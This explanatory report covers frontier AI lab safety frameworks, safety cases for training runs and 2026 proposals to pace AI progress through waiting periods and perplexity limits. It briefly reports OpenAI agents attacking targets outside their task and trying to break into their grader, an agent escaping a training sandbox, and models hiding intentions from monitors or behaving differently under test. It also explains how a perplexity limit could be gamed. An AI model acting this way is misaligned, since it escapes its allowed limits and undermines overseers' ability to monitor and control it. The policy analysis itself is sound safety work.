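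The labs' early safety frameworks tied the timing of tests to effective compute. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, required tests for dangerous abilities at least every time effective compute doubled, according to a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, *OpenAI preparedness framework*. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 set the interval at a fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 aimed for tests at every sixfold increase.

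Suppose that the last model a laboratory tested took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Its next run will use 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a method that is 1.5 times as efficient. The effective increase is

3 × 1.5 = 4.5 times

The table shows when each rule would require a test. The third column uses DeepMind's 2022 scaling formula, and the last column assumes that effective compute grows eightfold a year (fourfold from more compute and twofold from better algorithms).

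| Rule | Tests during the example run | Share of removable loss that could disappear between tests | Time between tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 2 times (OpenAI) | 44% and 89% of the way through | 10% | 4 months |
| Every 4 times (Anthropic) | 89% of the way through | 19% | 8 months |
| Every 6 times (Google DeepMind) | None | 24% | 10 months |

A dangerous ability could develop between two tests. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* points out that in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute. OpenAI's rule would have required at least two tests during that increase and Anthropic's at least one, but DeepMind's might have required none. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that labs should also set their thresholds with a margin, because no team of testers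 can find everything that internet users will later get a model to do.

Toby Ord has raised a more basic objection, that rules tied to training compute don't account for what a model gains from thinking longer. o1's exam scores, for example, rose when OpenAI let it make more attempts, without any further training. Reinforcement learning causes a similar problem if it adds a lot of ability for little compute. A rule based only on pretraining could have required almost no tests during OpenAI's long standstill in pretraining, even though its products kept improving.

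The early frameworks partly anticipated this. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's also called for tests after every three months of progress in fine-tuning, and OpenAI's called for them after any major algorithmic breakthrough. These tests catch improvements that the lab makes itself, but not all of those that other people make. Shah and colleagues warn that if someone outside the company finds a much better way to use a model already on sale, every customer may suddenly have abilities that nobody has tested for safety.

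### What the later versions kept

OpenAI based the April 2025 revision of its framework on what a model can do. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that a model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm and must have adequate safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability could create new routes to severe harm, so it needs safeguards during development. This largely meets Ord's objection in principle, because the obligations apply however the model acquired the ability, although in practice someone still has to decide when to test for it.

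The revised framework tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document to show how its practices fit Californian and European law, but kept the framework as the foundation. That August, OpenAI wanted to revise the framework again after preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*.

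Anthropic changed its policy more fundamentally. In *Core views*, the company said it planned to commit to developing models beyond a certain capability level only "if safety standards can be met". Its first Responsible Scaling Policy contained that commitment, including a pledge to pause if its safeguards fell behind. The third version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies instead on published roadmaps for safety work and reports on risk.

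A serious argument for the change is that if a careful company stops alone, less careful ones may overtake it. Shah and colleagues also say that restraint by other developers may not accomplish much if an incautious one races ahead. But no laboratory has kept a clear lead for long, so Anthropic would rarely have to pause under the new condition. The old pledge would have mattered most in a close race, when companies are more likely to cut corners.

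### The planning dilemma

If known methods are enough for AGI, safety research on today's models will mostly still apply, but there may be little time to finish it. If AGI needs a new method, researchers may have more time, but less of their present work will carry over. Suppose that a year of work on today's models is worth 0.9 if known methods suffice and 0.3 if they don't. A year of more basic research is worth nothing in the first case, because it comes too late, and 1 in the second. If p is the chance that known methods suffice, work on today's models is the better choice when

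0.9p + 0.3(1 − p) > 1 − p

which is true when p is above about 44%. The numbers are invented, but they show how two researchers with the same concern about safety could choose opposite projects because they disagree about scaling.

The choice also assumes that a new method would take a long time to arrive. Hassabis, for one, expects the missing breakthroughs within a few years. There are therefore four possibilities:

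| | AGI arrives soon | AGI arrives later |
|---|---|---|
| **Known methods suffice** | Present research applies, but there is little time to finish it | Present research applies, and there is time to finish it |
| **AGI needs a new method** | Little research applies, and there is little time to replace it | Less research applies, but there is time to replace it |

Google DeepMind's plan is poorly prepared for the worst case, in which the paradigm changes and the lab might have only months to respond. Shah and colleagues say they would have to "fundamentally reconsider" their approach after such a change.

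Isolating a model from the internet, limiting its access and keeping records it can't alter are useful for almost any kind of AI, so they would still be useful with a new architecture. Reading a model's written reasoning for signs of cheating, which OpenAI relies on heavily, is less likely to keep working, because a model with a new architecture might not write its reasoning down.

Safety researchers at the labs mostly work on today's models and make smaller bets on other approaches. Shah and colleagues focus on methods a company could use now, but say it is also worth investing in formal methods, the science of deep learning, and agent foundations (the mathematical study of goal-directed systems). Anthropic also spreads its research across a portfolio of approaches.

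OpenAI has put $7.5 million into The Alignment Project, a fund created by Britain's AI Security Institute, partly to support conceptual research outside the labs. The grant equals 0.001% of the $750 billion that OpenAI expects to spend on computing through 2030, but it helps make the fund one of the largest dedicated to independent alignment research. This division of labour makes sense because independent researchers can do theory without large computers, while only a few companies can study frontier models in depth.

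### Safety cases for training

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and trace them to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already suggested that AI developers use them to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

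The simplest safety case is that a model couldn't cause severe harm even if it tried. Shah and colleagues warned in 2025 that this argument might soon stop being valid. Once OpenAI could no longer rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, it needed a different argument for that risk, such as one based on evidence that the company would notice harmful behaviour and stop it in time.

OpenAI's proposed documentation covers three kinds of protection:

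- **Training.** Developers check the training tasks for flaws that would reward cheating, and track whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the automated graders shouldn't see a model's step-by-step reasoning, because a model could otherwise learn to hide its intentions there.
- **Containment.** Developers isolate the model and repeatedly attack their own defences, using partly trained versions of the same model.
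- **Monitoring.** An automatic system looks for misaligned actions and alerts a person. If nobody responds to a priority alert in time, the training run pauses by itself.

A colleague who didn't write the safety case then looks for flaws in it and writes a dissenting report, which the training team must answer. The case goes to senior leaders, including a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can stop the run, according to 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. If a problem later invalidates the safety case, OpenAI should be ready to pause every affected run immediately. It would also publish the results of investigations into serious incidents.

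The vetoes help most if the reviewers notice different things. If each had a 50% chance of spotting a fatal flaw and judged independently, at least one of the three would catch it 87.5% of the time. If they all relied on the same document and made the same mistakes, the chance could stay near 50%. The dissenting report should help, but its author and all three reviewers still work for the company that wants to finish the run. OpenAI's guidelines would give auditors enough access to check the case, but not a veto.

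In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz wasn't sure the proposal would be enough, but thought it would be "miles ahead" of existing practice if OpenAI fully carried it out. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new levels of capability bring new and complex behaviour. A safety case for AI relies much more on assumptions such as continuity, because nobody has data on an ability that no earlier model had, whereas engineers have years of data on how often a valve fails.

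By 18 November OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before public release. OpenAI accepts in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that these requirements slow its releases. It also says it should train frontier models without live internet access, because it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm.

The September guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, so a developer could greatly increase pretraining without writing a safety case until the next stage began. The early compute rules had almost the opposite problem, since they could miss what reinforcement learning added. The limits that OpenAI proposed in late 2026 would cover pretraining because they are based largely on perplexity, but perplexity does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning.

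## Why are lab leaders now proposing limits on AI progress?

Within twelve weeks in autumn 2026, leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI, who had spent years predicting AI progress, published three proposals to restrain it. Amodei wrote *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September and added a second part on 30 November. Pachocki proposed limits based on log-perplexity on 22 November, and Altman and Brockman published a broader proposal on 30 November.

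### The argument for waiting

All three proposals rest on similar reasoning. AI is improving fast, it has begun to speed up its own development, and people's ability to understand and monitor it isn't keeping pace. Developers should therefore delay more capable models until the safeguards are ready.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI is getting better at building its next generation. The fall in OpenAI's model loss during 2026 supports the claim about speed, though broader measures of ability rose less sharply. OpenAI disagrees about the cause, crediting its own acceleration mostly to research and compute, and only partly to automation.

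Pachocki thinks most of the danger lies ahead. He argues that simple ideas in deep learning have often gone unnoticed for years, so AI that looks for them could produce a rapid series of advances in pretraining "as soon as 2027", according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI, which fits Amodei's view better than Pachocki's. Naam (2026) is sceptical in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, and the slow growth in the work that OpenAI's staff can hand over to AI gives him some support.

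Outsiders will find the claim about monitoring hardest to check. Pachocki expects today's alignment audits to work less well on stronger models. He also expects those models to notice more often when they are being tested, which would make good behaviour in a test less informative. He thinks AI will help safety research too, but not fast enough. Amodei's main evidence is the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to break into the system grading them. He worries that in six to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. That would be between March and September 2027, though his record suggests that this may be too early.

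The conclusion also depends on researchers using the extra time well. Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because studying the models of that time to learn about dangerous AI was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He believes that today's models are worth studying and that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk, but he doesn't explain where that figure comes from. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) thinks that making the risk very small would take many years.

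The case for limits and the case for spending both depend on the forecast that scaling will continue to work. If OpenAI's loss keeps falling at its 2026 rate, a limit set at a loss of 0.70 would start to restrain it in April 2027. At the earlier, slower rate, the limit would restrain no one until August 2029. Someone who expected scaling to stall would have no reason to sign $895 billion of contracts or ask Congress for a speed limit, so a call for limits isn't a sign that a leader has lost faith in scaling.

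The limits and the contracts do pull in opposite directions, however. Anthropic owes $69.8 billion on its commitments within a year, or about $8 billion every six weeks, whether or not it has a new model to train. (It can use many of those chips to serve customers in the meantime.)

### Amodei asks for a law

In his September essay, Amodei proposed three steps. First, AI labs would admit outside evaluators and give them an employee's level of access, much as banks host resident supervisors. Companies and governments in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Third, the United States would seek an understanding with China. Amodei had already called for mandatory testing in June, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he wanted President Trump's executive order on AI to go further.

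Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turns this into an outline for legislation. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives a full summary of its five principles, which would apply only to frontier companies:

- Companies assess the risks each time they start to train a frontier model or use it internally, as well as when they release it, and they report serious incidents.
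- Government agencies or licensed outside bodies test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators can block a release, a training run or internal use.
- Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
- A much more capable model can't help to improve its successors for an initial 60 to 90 days, except in safety work. A qualified agency can lengthen the wait.
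- The agency sets capability thresholds, and companies can't train or deploy models beyond them without matching improvements in safety. Amodei prefers this to a cap on compute.

He calls the waiting period a control rod, like those that slow the reaction in a nuclear reactor. It would give people time to study a model before it shapes the next one. But it delays progress by much less than its length suggests, because research carries on with the previous model. Suppose that a new model makes research twice as fast as people alone would, and the model before it makes research 1.8 times as fast. In a 60-day wait, the company gets through

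60 × 1.8 / 2.0 = 54 days

of the research it would have done with the new model, so it loses only six days. The loss grows as the gap between models widens, and each generation adds another.

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests the rule in the AI Futures Project's model of how AI might accelerate, and finds that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. Lifland similarly projects that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months. These figures are all very uncertain, and their agreement adds little evidence because they come from the same group's modelling.

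On Gould and Bostock's figures, each day of waiting gains about 2.1 days. If that ratio holds for longer waits, gaining the extra year that Amodei wants would require a wait of nearly six months per model, and gaining two years would require almost a year. His agency could extend the wait that far, but the initial wait he proposes is much too short to meet his goal. If the sceptics are right that AI contributes little to research, waiting would gain even less time, though it would also be less necessary.

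### OpenAI proposes limits on the models themselves

In his post for OpenAI, Pachocki asks developers to agree on a first limit, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and on what they must achieve before they go past it. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Developers would also agree on how to test such models and how to attack one another's safety cases before first use.

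Log-perplexity has an advantage over compute as a basis for rules because it falls whatever the source of an improvement, and whether a person or an AI had the idea. If algorithms and chips together improve about fourfold a year, as Amodei estimates, a developer under a fixed spending cap could still have 16 times the effective compute after two years. A cap on FLOP would account for better chips but still miss the gains from better algorithms.

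Mint reports that Pachocki himself names several weaknesses, including that nobody knows the floor, which makes it hard to space the limits. If the floor is 0.60, DeepMind's formula implies that going from 0.76 to 0.70 takes about 24 times the effective compute. Another 24-fold increase would reach only about 0.66, so a second limit at 0.64, another 0.06 lower, would allow an increase of more than 400 times. Regulators who set limits at equal intervals would therefore permit a larger increase in effective compute each time.

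In their post for OpenAI, Altman and Brockman propose a more ambitious principle, "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". These limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Altman and Brockman argue that people might be unable to control even perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding. They would therefore limit the gap between people and AI even after researchers had solved alignment, whereas Amodei's thresholds would let a developer continue once the model was safe enough.

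Their other principle is that developers must show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. They say the test for the first threshold should be monitorability, meaning how well people can tell what a model is doing. They also favour perplexity, alongside other evaluations, as the measure of progress. But perplexity compares models with one another, and they don't explain how to convert it into a distance from human intelligence.

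| | Amodei | Pachocki | Altman and Brockman |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would the rule limit? | Using new models to build their successors, and training or deployment beyond set thresholds | Development beyond an agreed level | How far AI exceeds people |
| What is the measure? | Days since training, and capability tests | Log-perplexity and other measurements | Perplexity and other evaluations, with monitorability as the first safeguard test |
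| Is there a number? | 60 to 90 days, but no capability threshold | No, though he expects new abilities at 0.68 to 0.70 | No |
| Who decides? | A qualified agency, under a law | Developers, by agreement | Laboratories set common standards, and society decides how far AI should go |
| Who enforces it? | The government | Not specified | Not specified |

### What the companies have done themselves

OpenAI has twice paused work on its models. In August it stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models because an agent had escaped from a training sandbox, a supposedly sealed test environment. Altman and Brockman write that the September pause came "at a real competitive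 cost". They use it to argue for shared rules, since OpenAI didn't know whether its rivals were being as careful.

Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and may delay it further. Amodei said no incident prompted the decision, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The company used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and it found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. It is also holding back the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

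Anthropic also adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period as an experiment. For two weeks after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this almost laughably short. He assumes for the sake of argument that a self-improving AI would need six more generations to reach a dangerous level. Six waits would total only 84 days, and some research would continue during each one.

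These steps seem to conflict with Anthropic's S-1. As Mowshowitz reads it, the company told investors that it would accept embedded evaluators on its own but would do the rest of its pacing only if the whole industry joined in. Anthropic also says in the S-1 that its call to pace the frontier doesn't describe its own plans for developing or releasing models.

The conflict is smaller than it looks, because the steps Anthropic has taken alone barely slow its research. Lifland estimates that the six-week delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he suspects the figure is slightly higher. Amodei calls the same delay "very substantial", because the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Both can be right, because a model released six weeks late may lose customers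 to a rival while the researchers who would have trained it keep finding better methods.

The delay wasn't entirely new either. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that in October the S-1 had already disclosed a decision to put off pretraining by more than a month to protect the model's weights (its parameters) from theft. The filing presented this as a business risk. Shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines as a safety measure, though index funds also had to buy the stock that day.

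### Is log-perplexity a good basis for rules?

The most common complaint about OpenAI's proposals is that they omit essential terms. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) relays a Reuters report that Pachocki didn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. OpenAI staff replied that they weren't making a specific proposal yet. That is a fair answer for a first draft, and rivals would have had reason to distrust a number OpenAI picked alone. But if progress is as fast as Pachocki fears, OpenAI could reach 0.70 before the companies have agreed on anything.

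The tokenizer causes a more technical problem. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic cuts text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. If it used 10% more tokens for the same file, a model exactly as good as OpenAI's at 0.76 would score

0.76 / 1.1 ≈ 0.69

and break a limit of 0.70. OpenAI's staff say that adjusting for this is easy, and measuring the error per byte would do most of the work.

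Deliberate cheating is harder to fix. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) points out that a company could build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would predict ordinary text badly but be almost as useful. An even simpler trick would be to train a model to put 6% of its probability, at every step, on a token that never appears. The probability of each correct token then falls by 6%, which adds −ln(0.94), or about 0.06, to the loss. A model whose loss would otherwise be 0.70 would score 0.76. The company could block the useless token afterwards without making the model any less capable.

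An evaluator inside the company could catch this, so Pachocki's measure would work better with Amodei's embedded evaluators. Davidmanheim also thinks a pretrained model's loss is harder to game than most alternatives.

Pachocki acknowledges that reinforcement learning and longer thinking could still improve under a limit on pretraining. His "other measurements" might cover them, but he doesn't say which measurements he means. Zach Stein-Perlman, in a comment on Davidmanheim's post, asks whether OpenAI would allow all post-training under its limit. He also argues that the research matters more than the models. Laboratories would keep developing better methods while a limit was in place. After a year at Amodei's fourfold rate, the same chips would provide four times the effective compute, and a company that had also tripled its spending could increase its effective compute twelvefold as soon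 as the limit was lifted. Safety teams that rely on gradual progress are least prepared for a sudden jump like this.

Stein-Perlman and Lifland would therefore rather cap the compute that companies spend on AI research. Larsen and colleagues think a perplexity limit would be good, though not as good as other ways of slowing down, and could be part of a larger system. A cap on research compute would slow the discovery of new methods, but someone would have to decide which work counts as research. Amodei's waiting period has a similar problem, because it exempts safety work and Anthropic itself decides which of its own work qualifies.

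### Who checks, and who gains?

Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date in November or will see when pretraining begins. The blogger believes the schedule did change, since false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, but the company alone decides when its safety work is finished. Amodei's answer is embedded evaluators. Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and practices, and METR has since published its estimate of how much faster the models were improving.

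However, the evaluators don't yet have everything the companies promised. Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that they have less access than an employee, partly because the laboratories have trade secrets to protect. He also supports mandatory risk reports and outside tests, but worries that a company could meet these requirements only formally. An audit can only inform the public about the danger unless somebody can stop a model that fails.

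Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, objects to giving anyone that power. According to Freedom Bunker, he argues that Amodei discusses aligning AI at length but says nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off, and that incumbents with large legal teams would end up writing the rules. Amodei does ask for a well-defined process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland expects judgments to be disputed anyway because the science of risk assessment is so immature, but he prefers that to letting companies judge themselves.

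Amodei's plan also differs from what a company would ask for if it only wanted protection, since it exempts smaller developers, lets states pass stricter laws and keeps companies liable for harm even when they follow the rules. But a common limit on capability could still help the incumbents. Once several of them had reached it, none could overtake the others with a better model, so they would compete on price and service, where those with the most chips and customers have an advantage. OpenAI and Anthropic might benefit from that even if they proposed the limits sincerely.

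### Responses from rivals and governments

Microsoft's Suleyman backed OpenAI's disclosure, published a comparable figure for his company's model and promised to keep sharing its pretraining progress. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural measure to track and build limits around, and urged other companies to publish their own figures.

Google DeepMind doesn't appear to have endorsed any of the three proposals by early December. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. On the day that Amodei and Altman published their calls for limits, the *Financial Times* ran an interview with Kavukcuoglu about Google's models helping to build their successors. If Google DeepMind doesn't join, a voluntary limit would mean OpenAI and Anthropic letting a rival pass them. Amodei concludes that the rules have to be compulsory.

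Governments have so far agreed to less than the companies are asking for. In September the White House and leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord, which Amodei says recommends measures similar to embedded evaluators. The US government also set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Altman asked the UN Security Council that month for shared standards on frontier AI.

Some members of Congress want to go much further. Representative Greg Casar responded to Amodei's second essay by saying "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control", and he and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would do so, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Amodei rejects a ban or a full pause because he thinks that authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, that the benefits of AI are large, and that safe development is possible. Lifland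 answers that the American lead over China is much shorter than the slowdown safety requires, so the United States should pause AI research now and use the time to negotiate. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included everyone, which would show how much of his objection is about China.

*Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) notes that Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January. Any federal law on waiting periods would also need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Anthropic plans to start pretraining its next model in January.
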